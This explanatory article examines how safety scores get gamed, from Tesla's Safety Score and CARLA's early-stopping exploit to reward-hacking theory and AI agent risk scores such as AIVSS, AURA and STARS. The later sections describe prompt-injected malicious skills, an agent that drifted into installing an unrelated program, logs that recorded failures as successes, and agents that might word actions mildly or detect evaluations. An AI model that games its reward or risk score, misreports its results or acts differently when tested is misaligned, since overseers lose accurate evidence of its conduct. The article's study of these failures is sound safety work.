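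The incentive was real, though. CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Safety Score Algorithm Is Extremely Sensitive* reports that its writer scored 97 instead of 100 one day after stopping quickly for a light that turned yellow at a bad moment. On a filmed drive that Loveday describes, another owner lost points for braking, turning and following, but not for driving too fast, ignoring red lights or failing to signal.

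Under Tesla's first formula, a driver with no other faults scores 97 if hard braking makes up about 1.5 percent of their braking time. For someone who brakes for two minutes in a day, that is 1.8 seconds. The driver can also lower this share by braking moderately more often. Another two minutes of moderate braking would halve it and raise the score to 98.6. Drivers could therefore raise their scores by circling the block, although the extra miles exposed them to more crash risk. Vice pointed out that insurers usually reward people for driving less.

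The danger of running the yellows depends on how the lights are timed. American engineers commonly set the yellow for a driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at about 3 m/s², close to Tesla's 0.3 g. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), this gives a yellow of about 3.5 seconds, in which a car covers 52 metres. A driver closer than that can reach the junction before the red without speeding up. But a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 61 metres to stop without exceeding 0.3 g. Between 52 and 61 metres from the junction, that driver has to choose between being marked down for hard braking and running a red light. So some of the drivers who ran yellows to protect their scores were probably in little danger. The stop signs and the cyclist are more worrying, because signal timing gives no protection in those cases.

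In March 2023, about 18 months after the first posts, Tesla North's *Tesla Launches Safety Score Beta 2.0 with Added Scoring Factors* reported that Tesla had changed the rule in version 2.0. The score now ignores braking while the car detects a yellow light. Drive Tesla Canada noted that owners had often criticised the old rule for encouraging people to drive through yellow lights. Version 2.0 also added penalties for driving above 85 mph and for driving without a seat belt.

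The exemption only partly fixed the problem. According to Tesla, it requires a newer on-board computer, and braking for a yellow light still counts if the cameras miss the light. A firm stop for a cyclist still lowers the score. Drivers who approach a yellow light too fast and have to brake hard are also exempt.

Since Version 3.0, owners can also raise the displayed score by driving more miles with FSD, because those miles count as 100. Whether this is gaming depends on whether FSD is safer than the owner on those roads.

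### Stopping early in the CARLA driving score

Developers of driving software have also found gaps in their scores, and one team worked out the mathematics. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard. A program's driving score on each route is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by an infraction penalty that starts at 1. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction in that version multiplied the penalty by a fixed factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

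Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that this formula can reward a program for giving up. The argument has three steps:

1. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction that the program completes, and I the average factor by which one kilometre of driving shrinks the penalty. After xL kilometres, the penalty is I^(xL).
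2. The expected score is therefore 100 · x · I^(xL). Driving further increases x but shrinks the penalty.
3. The slope of this curve is 100 · I^(xL) · (1 + xL ln I). It is positive at first and reaches zero at x = −1/(L ln I), which is the best place to stop. (The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so x is positive.)

The researchers estimated I at 0.43 for their own program, TransFuser++, which means that its penalty factor fell by 57 percent with each kilometre. The official test routes averaged 10.295 kilometres. Since ln 0.43 is −0.844, the best fraction of the route to drive is 1 / (10.295 × 0.844) = 0.115, or 1.18 kilometres. That distance is −1/ln I, which doesn't depend on the route length L, so the program should stop after 1.18 kilometres even if the route is 50 kilometres long.

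Stopping early raises the score on these routes whenever I is below 0.907. For a program whose only fault is hitting other vehicles, that means more than one collision every 5.3 kilometres.

The team tested the tactic on the public validation routes, stopping the car after about a kilometre:

| TransFuser++ | Keeps driving | Stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Route completed | 68.5% | 11.5% |
| Infraction penalty (1 is best) | 0.04 | 0.43 |
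| Driving score | 0.96 | 5.10 |

The score rose fivefold, although the program was no better at driving. On a real road, the higher-scoring version would leave the car stationary in a traffic lane.

For the 2024 competition, the team chose a stopping distance of 1.5 kilometres because L and I were only estimates. Its program came first on one track and second on the other. None of the leading entries completed more than 18.1 percent of the test routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all the good entries stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. Some may have got stuck, but the top-scoring entry's technical report acknowledged stopping early deliberately.

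Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed basing the penalty on infractions per kilometre. The organisers chose a different remedy. CARLA announced that from March 2025 a new version would remove the advantage of stopping, which went against the spirit of the leaderboard. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is now 1 / (1 + the sum of all infraction points), with 1 point for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.4 for a red light. If a program collects k points per kilometre, its expected score is roughly

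100x / (1 + kLx)

This always rises with x, so a program that makes mistakes at a steady rate no longer gains by stopping, though it gains little by continuing. With two vehicle collisions per kilometre, it would score 6.1 for half of a 10.295-kilometre route and 6.5 for all of it. A much better program could still gain by stopping if it could tell where it was likely to fail. If it had driven 80 percent of a route perfectly and expected to hit one vehicle in the rest, it would score 80 by stopping and 59 by finishing with that collision.

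Scores under the new formula also can't be compared with scores under the old one. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) ran TransFuser++ on the validation routes under the new formula without early stopping. It scored 4.44, completed 39 percent of the distance and had 1.6 collisions per kilometre. That score is close to the 5.10 it earned under the old formula by parking after a kilometre.

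Adding a collision-warning signal to the program raised the score by 14 percent but cut collisions per kilometre by only 2 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from something else, such as getting further along the route. A reader who took the score for a measure of crash risk would overestimate the improvement, even though no one gamed the score.

### Miles per disengagement

From the mid-2010s, California's DMV required companies that tested automated vehicles to file an annual report of every disengagement. A disengagement was a switch to manual control because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Journalists and companies divided test miles by disengagements and used the result to rank developers.

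In the 2019 reports, the Chinese company Baidu had more miles per disengagement than Waymo, about 18,000 compared with about 13,000. But Baidu's figure came from six disengagements in 108,000 miles, and Waymo's from 110 in 1.45 million. With six disengagements, Baidu's true figure could plausibly have been from 8,000 to 49,000 miles, so its lead may have been luck.

Companies also had to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. Apple reported about one disengagement per 1.1 miles for 2018. Partway through that year, it switched from counting every takeover to counting only those it considered important, and its figure for the later period was about 2,000 miles per disengagement. The new count may well have been closer to what the rule required, but the change in definition changed the figure far more than any plausible improvement in the software could have.

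A company could also raise its average miles per disengagement by testing on easier roads. Suppose its software averages 1,000 miles per disengagement in the city and 20,000 on the freeway. With 10,000 test miles on each, its overall average would be about 1,900. If it moved 8,000 of the city miles to the freeway, the average would rise to about 6,900, even though the company would be testing less where its software is weakest.

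The most dangerous incentive was to tell test drivers to wait before taking over. Early takeovers prevent crashes, but they add to the count, which matters to a company that cares about its ranking. Kyle Vogt, then president of Cruise, rejected the figure as a measure of safety in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020), and Waymo made similar criticisms. The objection is sound, even though both had an interest in the matter. A takeover rate depends on the driver's caution as well as the software's ability, and the reports didn't separate the two.

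The figure also became less relevant as the technology advanced. The reports covered only testing, so they left out commercial robotaxi rides, and a car with nobody at the wheel has no driver to take over. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD were exempt. In 2025, the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect driving and of vehicles that become immobilised, and it based the rules it adopted in April 2026 on this proposal. The number of system failures reported depends less on how nervous the test driver is, although the company still has to decide what counts as a failure.

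### Training a program on TTC

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and a training algorithm strengthens those that earn more reward. If TTC is part of the reward, the algorithm searches for any behaviour that improves TTC.

In *Safe, efficient, and comfortable velocity control based on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving* (2020), Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained a program to follow recorded freeway vehicles in simulation. The reward penalised low TTC and jerky acceleration and favoured a headway typical of human drivers. The program's lowest TTC fell below 5 seconds in 8 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for the human drivers in the recordings, and it kept its headway between 1 and 2 seconds.

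The result shows that training on TTC can produce sensible driving, at least in this simple task. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the researchers judged the program by the same quantities they had trained it to improve. The reward also needed the headway term, because a reward based on TTC alone would not have penalised tailgating.

Adding a crash penalty doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the penalty can be too small. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues (2023) examined reward functions from published research and calculated how often a program could crash before staying parked would earn a higher reward. Under every function they could analyse this way, a program could crash far more often than drunk teenage drivers do and still score higher than if it had stayed parked.

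### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) answers the question of whether a designer could choose a reward that a program cannot exploit. It compares a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the program receives. The pair is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

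Their main result is that almost every proxy is hackable if a program can adopt any policy, including policies that choose at random between actions. The exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the useless case in which either the proxy or the true reward gives all policies the same score.

Total reward is a weighted sum of how often events happen, so a driver can offset more of one event with fewer of another. Suppose the true reward subtracts 1 point for each hard stop and 5 for each red light run, while the proxy subtracts 1 for each hard stop and ignores red lights. A driver who makes two fewer hard stops and runs one more red light gains 2 points on the proxy and loses 3 on the true reward. Raising the proxy's weight for red lights to 4 would make this exchange unprofitable, but a driver who avoided nine hard stops by running two red lights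 would still gain 1 point on the proxy and lose 1 on the true reward. Some exchange like this exists whenever the proxy's weights are not proportional to the true ones and the driver can adjust the two behaviours separately.

The result depends on that freedom. If a developer chooses among a finite number of policies, such as three finished releases, a useful proxy that can't be hacked always exists. Suppose the true scores of the releases are 9, 7 and 4. A proxy that gives them 2, 2 and 1 ties the best two but never ranks a worse release above a better one. The theorem doesn't show how to find such a proxy, and checking one requires knowing the true scores. It also doesn't establish whether training will lead to a policy that raises the proxy score while lowering the true one, or how much harm would follow.

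In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) found that as training improves the proxy, the true reward often rises for a while and then falls. They derived a rule for stopping training before the fall. The rule requires a limit on how far the proxy and the true reward can diverge, and it may stop training too early and give up some real improvement.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, started from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some existing policy, such as ordinary human driving. If r is that correlation and g is the improvement in the proxy, then

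true improvement ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

Both improvements are measured in standard deviations. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the old one's. With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 0.5, a D of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.07. With the same correlation and proxy gain but a D of 4, the lower bound is −0.41, so the true reward might have fallen. A surrogate measure that tracks crashes well for human drivers therefore gives less assurance as software drives less like them.

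### Gaming with and without intent

Optimizing a score can reveal a gap between the score and the true aim that nobody was looking for. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks to control some of the cars in a simulation of traffic merging onto a highway. The true aim was short journey times, but the reward was average speed. A larger network learned to keep its own cars from merging, which kept the highway traffic fast but made the average journey take much longer. A smaller network did not learn to do this. A more capable network can therefore do worse on the true aim under the same reward.

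Nobody in that experiment cheated, whereas Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and cut their pollution only while it lasted. The CARLA competitors fall between the two. They exploited the formula knowingly but within the rules, and Zimmerlin and colleagues published the flaw along with a correction. A developer's motives can also be hard to judge from outside. A developer that raises the guaranteed braking in its RSS settings from 4 to 6 m/s² makes many unsafe gaps count as safe, but it may sincerely believe that the higher value is right.

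The harm on the road doesn't depend on whether anyone meant to game the score, but intent matters for blame and for the choice of remedy. Fines and inspections can deter a company from fitting test-detecting software. They have no effect on a training algorithm, which exploits its reward without intent, so its designers have to correct the reward or limit how far the algorithm can optimise it.

### When a gamed score still improves safety

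People who chase a score may also do much of what its designers hoped for. CleanTechnica's *I'd Bet Tesla's "Safety Score" Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) acknowledges that the score could tempt people to run stop signs. But it suggests that most drivers brake too much because they follow too closely and don't look far enough ahead, and that the score led them to keep a longer gap and look further ahead. InsideEVs' *It's Not Just You* describes owners who coast towards every junction and let other cars go ahead to keep their distance. Some also avoid certain roads or times of day. Coasting and keeping a longer gap probably reduce the risk of a crash, even if drivers only want a higher score.

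Teslarati's *Tesla's Safety Score system will be key to in-house insurance's affordability* reports that Tesla's finance chief said in October 2021 that customers using the score were 30 percent less likely to have a collision than those who weren't. The figure came from almost 150,000 cars and over 100 million miles. Tesla's first formula equates a score of 93 with one collision per million miles. At that rate, the cars would have had about 100 collisions, give or take 20, so a 30 percent difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

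Self-selection could easily explain this, however. These owners had volunteered for scoring and had a strong reason to drive carefully for a few weeks. The average car had covered only about 670 miles while being scored, too few to show whether the habits would last once the owner had the software.

An average improvement can also hide people whose driving got worse. Suppose that chasing a score makes 90 percent of drivers 20 percent less likely to crash and the other 10 percent twice as likely. Collisions fall by 8 percent overall, but both groups' scores may rise, and the second group's worse driving also endangers cyclists and pedestrians who never agreed to take part. To find out whether a score helps on balance, Tesla would have to compare collisions between similar owners with and without it, ideally by choosing at random who gets scored first.

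The finance chief also said that drivers in the top tier of scores had several times fewer collisions than those in lower tiers. If so, the score still separated safer drivers from more dangerous ones despite the gaming, at least in its first weeks. That may be enough for an insurer setting prices, but it doesn't show that raising a score from 90 to 99 makes a driver safer, because careful people would have scored well anyway.

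## Risk scores for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as files, browsers, code or accounts. Like the developer of a new driving program, a company that wants to use an agent has to judge the danger before it has a record of harm. Security researchers have therefore proposed agent risk scores, which numerically rate the danger of an agent, one of its tools or an action it proposes.

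If a company uses an agent to answer email, its security team can score risk at four stages. The team can score the agent before anyone uses it, when the team knows which accounts the agent can reach but not what people will ask it to do. It can score a skill, an add-on of instructions and code that gives the agent a new ability, before installing it. It can score a proposed action, such as sending a file to an outside address, just before the agent acts. This is a runtime score, because software can use it to allow, alter or stop the action. Finally, the team can score a finished run from its logs. The team has the most evidence at this stage, but the agent has already sent the file, so the score, like PET, comes too late for a warning.

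### AIVSS: a software flaw and the agent around it

Security teams already rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has extended it to agents in a system called AIVSS. The reasoning is that a database flaw does more damage in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool. Version 0.8 starts from the flaw's CVSS score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

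AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

- F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools, memory that lasts between sessions and the ability to modify itself. Each counts as 0, 0.5 or 1.
- T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists (the default) and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
- M is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

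In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, but the ten factors add up to 6.5, which raises the score to 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.1, in the "High" band. The assistant gets a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goal during the conversations. Under OWASP's scoring guide, however, only agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, get the full point. With half a point, the score would be 6.7, or "Medium". The half-point matters because OWASP tells users to act on differences between bands and ignore small differences within a band.

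It also isn't always clear what the factors describe. In an example about a criminal who uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, the factors describe the criminal's agent, not the company's.

The formula also narrows the range of scores. In the ten examples, the CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but the AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0. If an agent's factors add up to 8, even a trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets 7.8, so almost every flaw in that agent is rated High or Critical. Strong safeguards, however, multiply the score by 0.67. This limits it to 6.7, which is Medium, whatever the agent controls. In another example, false data leads a water-treatment agent to shut off a city's supply, which scores 9.2. An assessor who considered the safeguards strong would give it 6.1. OWASP chose 0.67 to express that no safeguard removes all the risk, and calls the value provisional.

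As validation, OWASP cites a December 2025 survey in which contributors ranked the ten risks. They put access-control violations first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. But goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten worked examples. Its worked example may be milder than the cases the contributors had in mind, so the survey neither supports nor refutes the formula. OWASP does not compare the scores with actual incidents.

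### AURA: a weighted average for each action

AURA scores an agent's actions, either in advance or while the agent is running. As Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, describe it, a language model identifies the contexts that matter for an action, such as an untrusted website, and the dimensions of risk, such as consent, privacy and reversibility. It then gives each pair of context c and dimension d a score s between 0 and 1. The overall score is

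γ = 100 × Σ_d u_d (Σ_c p_c|d × s_c,d) / Σ_d u_d

where u_d is the weight of a dimension and p_c|d is the share of that weight that goes to each context. The shares within a dimension add up to 1, so γ is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100. With the sample thresholds, an action below 30 gets automatic approval, one from 30 to 60 triggers safeguards such as a confirmation prompt, and anything higher goes to a person.

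Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50 percent of the weight to universal dimensions such as fairness, transparency and privacy, 40 percent to the rules of the field, and 10 percent to risks specific to the action. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a company's only backup, and only the action-specific part reflects the danger. Even if that part gets the maximum score, γ is 10 and the deletion is approved automatically. A sensible scorer would probably also assign some risk for reliability or accountability, but the other dimensions would have to average 0.22 for γ to reach 30.

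AURA comes with one sample case and no experiment. In the sample case, an agent is about to submit personal data to an untrusted website. The action has a γ of 58, and the agent must first ask the user to confirm the email address. Satta Chiris and Mishra say the benefits include fewer unwanted registrations and data leaks, but they give no counts. The sample case doesn't show whether actions with a high γ do more harm than actions with a low one.

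### The Skill Agentic Risk Score

OpenClaw is an agent platform with more than 60,000 skills, many of them from outside contributors. In one campaign, attackers placed 1,184 malicious skills in its marketplace despite official vetting. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for vetting skills. A language model reads each skill and rates it from 0 to 3 on five dimensions.

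| Dimension | Weight | What a rating of 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction fidelity risk | 2 | Outside text enters the skill's instructions unchecked, so an attacker can hijack it |
| Data gravity | 1.5 | The skill can reach private keys, health records or payment details |
| Action irreversibility | 1.5 | It deletes, sends, publishes or pays |
| Blast radius | 2 | Harm can spread to other systems or organisations |
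| Chain amplification | 2 | It makes other skills much more dangerous |

The score is the weighted sum divided by 2.7, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 10. A skill that scores below 4 is "Benign". One that scores from 4 to 6.9 is "Suspicious" and goes to a test run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the skill does. The "Malicious" band starts at 7, but Hossain and colleagues give that verdict only if the sandbox log shows harmful behaviour.

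A skill whose actions are completely irreversible, but which has a zero on the other four dimensions, gets a score of (1.5 × 3) / 2.7 = 1.7. A skill with a mild 1 on all five dimensions gets (2 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 2 + 2) / 2.7 = 3.3, twice as much. Both are Benign, so neither goes to the sandbox. An irreversible skill that can also reach the most sensitive data, such as one that permanently deletes its user's private keys, still gets only 3.3.

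Hossain and colleagues gave irreversibility a lower weight because it amplifies the harm of an attack but does not give an attacker a way in. That is reasonable, but a factor that amplifies harm should multiply the others, and this formula adds it. Still, a skill with maximum irreversibility will usually score on other factors too. A skill that can delete a platform's customer records would also score for blast radius and data, and a 2 on each would raise its total to 4.3, enough for a sandbox test.

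This score has the most direct validation of the four schemes. Hossain and colleagues tested their method on 78 skills known to be malicious and 22 benign ones, and it flagged all 78 and none of the 22. The marketplace's own scanner flagged only 3 of the 19 skills that relied on prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in text that the agent reads. The average ratings they publish give malicious skills scores between 5.1 and 6.6, depending on the type of attack, and benign skills a score of 1.7. The score separates the two groups well on average, although the completely irreversible skill also scores 1.7.

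The result depends heavily on which language model does the rating. With the rest of the method unchanged, the average score was 5.06 with Qwen2.5-32B as the judge and 1.74 with Mixtral-8x7B. Changing the judge can lower the average for a collection of skills to about the level of a harmless one.

### STARS: what a skill could do and what this request makes it do

A skill that runs commands on a computer is harmless when a user wants a list of files. The same skill is dangerous if a web page has just instructed the agent to collect passwords and send them to a stranger. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, call the danger in what a skill can do its capability risk, and the danger in a particular use of it the activation risk. Their system scores each proposed call in three steps:

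1. Compute a capability score from the skill's permissions, description and source. Permission to run code has a weight of 1.00, for example, reading files 0.65 and sending email 0.24.
2. Compute an activation score from five signals: the intent of the request, how sensitive its details are, how trustworthy earlier tool outputs were, what has happened so far in the run, and whether untrusted data is flowing into a risky action.
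3. Put both scores on a common scale and combine them. The default is 0.55 × capability + 0.45 × activation.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,000 proposed calls. The hardest part is 450 calls with indirect prompt injection, a type of attack they had left out of the training data. Of these calls, 164 were dangerous enough to block. A reviewer with time to check 45 of the 450 would find about 16 dangerous ones by picking at random, 25 by picking those with the highest combined scores, and only about four by picking those with the highest capability scores. Their main measure of how well a ranking puts the dangerous calls first was 0.439 for the combined score, 0.405 for activation alone and 0.364 for no audit.

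So the request and its context add useful information when the attack is new. But with familiar types of attack, the top 45 calls included nine dangerous ones, about as many as with the capability score alone and slightly more than the eight expected by chance.

STARS is much weaker as an automatic gate. With thresholds that blocked no harmless calls, it caught 2.5 percent of malicious calls in the familiar set and 16 percent in the new one. Stricter thresholds caught 24 percent in the familiar set and 52 percent in the new one, but also blocked 15 and 34 percent of harmless calls, respectively.

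The benchmark doesn't measure harm, because nobody carried out these calls to see what would happen. Zhang and colleagues had no independent ratings of how risky each call was, so they made each target from a label (allow, escalate or block), weighted 65 percent, and a heuristic, weighted 35 percent. The labels for HERMES, the network that predicts traffic conflicts, had a similar weakness.

### The agent's own account

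In the Tempe crash, TTC calculated from the car's own data gave no early warning because the software had wrongly predicted the pedestrian's path. A risk score for an agent can fail in the same way if its inputs come from the agent. Hossain and colleagues ran a browser skill on a machine that lacked the program it needed. All ten tasks failed, but the log recorded them as successes, so a score based on its status messages would have counted no failures.

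A proposal can also leave out the facts that decide whether it is safe. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) discusses an agent that proposes putting a mobile-phone cell to sleep to save energy. Its proposal includes a risk score but not the spare capacity of the neighbouring cells. In the paper's design, the software that carries out the action can fetch such evidence itself, and it checks again just before acting in case the network has changed.

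An agent's written reasoning has the same limitation. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a risk score for agents at banks and a monitor that raises an alarm when an agent's stated reasoning drifts from an approved pattern. The paper treats that reasoning as an imperfect proxy, because a model's explanation can leave out things that influenced its answer.

This parallel with driving holds well, but checking an agent is often easier than checking a car's perception. An evaluator can check directly whether a file exists, and a bank can confirm a payment without relying on the agent that made it.

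### Harmless steps that add up

Scores for single actions can miss harm that builds up over several steps, much as TTC can miss a chain reaction. Reading a contract, summarising it and emailing the summary are all routine, but together they can leak a trade secret. If each step has a γ of 20 in AURA, all three get automatic approval.

Hossain and colleagues recorded an agent run that went wrong gradually. They installed a skill described as a simple updater and asked the agent for a routine version check. Over about half an hour, the agent made at least 22 tool calls and tried to install an unrelated trading program. The installation failed only because the agent lacked administrator rights, and the agent kept going for another seven minutes.

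The designers know about this problem, so the Skill Agentic Risk Score includes a chain-amplification rating and STARS uses the history of the run. The evidence that this history helps is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the activation score's rank correlation with the target fell from 0.130 to 0.098, but the score got slightly better at ranking the most dangerous calls first.

Harm can also pass from one agent to another. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj add 15 points to an agent's risk score for every failed agent upstream of it and 5 for every blocked one. In their simulation of 17 agents, when a trade-execution agent failed, the score of a report formatter three steps downstream rose from 4.8 to 29.8. The penalty stays at zero if every agent passes its test, even if the agents cause harm in combination.

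### Missing exposure

None of the four formulas includes how often an agent acts. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm and a score low enough for automatic approval. An agent that performs it once a year is no cause for concern, but one that performs it 10,000 times a day will cause serious harm about once every 100 days.

The share of malicious cases in a test also matters. In the test of the Skill Agentic Risk Score, 78 percent of the skills were malicious. If the marketplace held 60,000 skills, including all 1,184 from the attack, the share there would be about 2 percent. The test produced no false alarms among its 22 benign skills, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13 percent. At that rate, scanning the marketplace would produce more than 7,000 false alarms and find fewer than 1,200 malicious skills.

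Raw event counts are also a poor measure of risk without a denominator. Hossain and colleagues attribute 31,068 log events to privilege abuse and 12,705 to supply-chain attacks, but the log covers only four skills. In one session, attempts to install software continued after the user had disconnected, so a single fault could produce many events. Tesla's automatic emergency braking activations also came in clusters, but Tesla could divide them by miles driven. Agents have no equally natural unit, because their tasks range from a single email to a month of bookkeeping.

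### Weights without a source

Tesla fitted the weights in its Safety Score to billions of miles of driving, whereas most of the weights in the agent scores are design choices. AIVSS gives an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language as many points as one with broad access to a company's cloud systems. AURA's weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent are only an example. Zhang and colleagues did tune the balance between capability and activation, but only to their own labels.

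Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj show how much such choices matter. One of their simulated agents only indexes documents and has 60 read-only tools. A simple sum of impact and tools gives it a score of 32, close to the top tier. They limit the points for tools to 20 and give them less weight, which lowers the score to 9.2, in the lowest tier. This fixes the ranking in this case, but only because the rest of the formula outweighs the tools. The indexer still gets 20 points for its tools, while the agent that executes trades gets 13. They call the limit of 20 a design parameter that a real user would have to calibrate.

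### Optimizing against the score

OWASP recommends using AIVSS results to decide how much review an agent needs before release. This gives a team in a hurry a reason to describe its safeguards as partial instead of weak, which would lower the manipulated assistant's score from 7.1 to 5.9 and take it out of the High band. OWASP tries to prevent this by making "weak" the default until an assessor can show that the safeguards work.

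Oversight labels create a similar temptation. In the scheme for banks, a portfolio-risk agent that runs without review scores 31.8, in the top tier. If the bank declares that a person approves every action, the score falls to 10.2, in the lowest tier. The agent is much safer if that person reads each request, but approving four hundred a day without reading them adds almost no safety.

Attackers also write some skills, a problem that driving scores mostly don't face. Hossain and colleagues warn that attackers may study their rubric and write skills to suit the particular models that act as judges. Their test can't show how well the score would work against such attackers, because all the malicious skills in it had already been flagged by public scanners. And if a developer trained an agent to keep its own risk score low, Goodhart's law would apply as it does to a driving program that earns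 reward for a long TTC. The agent might learn to avoid danger, or it might only learn to describe its actions in milder words.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

Driving measures are based on physical quantities. Given the same positions, speeds and motion model, any two engineers will calculate the same TTC in seconds. There is no agreed way to measure how close an AI agent is to causing harm. An email to a colleague and an email to a competitor can differ by one letter in the address, and a γ of 58 has no unit. That is why two language models can produce averages of 5.06 and 1.74 for the same skills.

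Driving measures can also be checked against crash records, though these are incomplete. Tesla's AEB counts looked misleading only because readers could compare them with its collisions. For agents, the evidence consists of 100 skills, 3,000 constructed calls, a survey of contributors and a simulation. Without a large record of what agents did and what harm followed, nobody can estimate p, the share of flagged events that end in harm. A company therefore can't convert a score of 7 into an expected number of incidents, or find out whether 7 is worse than 6.

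Agents may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to detect emissions tests, but an agent may recognise a test without anyone having planned it. Some language models have shown signs of detecting when they are being evaluated. A good score in a sandbox may therefore not predict how safely an agent behaves in ordinary use.

AI agents are easier to control than automated cars in one respect. Most emails, payments and deletions can wait while someone gathers more evidence, whereas a car closing on a cyclist has to act within a second or two.

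### What the designers reply

The most direct answer to the irreversibility example comes from AURA. Besides γ, it has a concentration coefficient, which is 200 times the weighted standard deviation of the individual scores. It is 0 when the risk is spread evenly and approaches 100 when the scores are split between the two extremes. Applied to the two skills from the earlier example, with their ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, it gives

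| Skill | Skill Agentic Risk Score | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility 3, everything else 0 | 1.7 | 75 |
| A rating of 1 on all five dimensions | 3.3 | 0 |

For an action with a low score and a high variance, Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers. That is the right response to the irreversible skill, and the second number takes almost no computation. But the coefficient uses the same weights as the score. If irreversibility had only 1 percent of the weight, a maximum rating for it would give a concentration of 20, which is easy to overlook. The sample thresholds apply only to γ, so whoever installs AURA has to decide what concentration should stop an action.

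OWASP responds to the charge of false precision by telling users not to average scores and to treat them as one input among many. It also points out that the parts of the score can help a team choose a remedy. If most of the assistant's 7.1 comes from the ten factors rather than the flaw, the team should restrict the agent's memory and autonomy before working on a patch, and that advice is useful even if 7.1 is wrong.

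Hossain and colleagues recommend combining several judges, which would reduce the influence of any one model, though judges with similar training may make the same mistakes. They also require evidence from the sandbox before they call a skill malicious. Only six of the 78 malicious skills met that standard, so in practice the score is mainly a way to choose which skills to examine more closely.

Zhang and colleagues make the most modest claim, presenting STARS as a way to decide which calls a person should review first, alongside the usual screening of skills. For this, the score only has to put the calls in a useful order, so it needs neither a physical unit nor a known p. In their test, a reviewer with time for 45 calls would find 25 dangerous ones by following the score and 16 by checking at random. That is a real gain, but the other 139 dangerous calls ranked too low for that reviewer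 to reach.

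## Using several measures and fixed limits instead of one score

A reviewer who works down a single ranking may never reach the dangerous cases near the bottom. Developers and regulators can lower that risk by keeping several measures separate, setting fixed limits on some of them, and collecting some evidence outside the system under test. Each method corrects a particular weakness of a single score but has its own drawbacks.

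### A measure for each kind of harm

A score can't reflect a harm that none of its inputs describe, so Waymo's cars could pass stopped school buses without affecting TTC or the crash rate. The remedy is to list the harms first and then choose a measure for each, with its own denominator. School bus violations could be counted per 1,000 stopped buses, and obstruction could be measured in minutes of delay per emergency call.

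TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a British study, argues that a single measure based on traffic statistics is not enough. It recommends combining lagging indicators, which count outcomes such as injuries, with leading indicators, which count precursors such as near misses. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an American industry group, also recommended a set of metrics for decisions about deploying robotaxis and delivery vehicles (AVSC, 2021).

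Leading indicators differ in how well they pick out crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP 2 driving study. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and TTC 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving. This means that, given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, distance ranks the crash as more dangerous 88 percent of the time and TTC 83 percent. Normal driving is so much more common than crashes that either measure, used alone, would mostly produce false alarms. The drivers were human, so the result may not hold for software.

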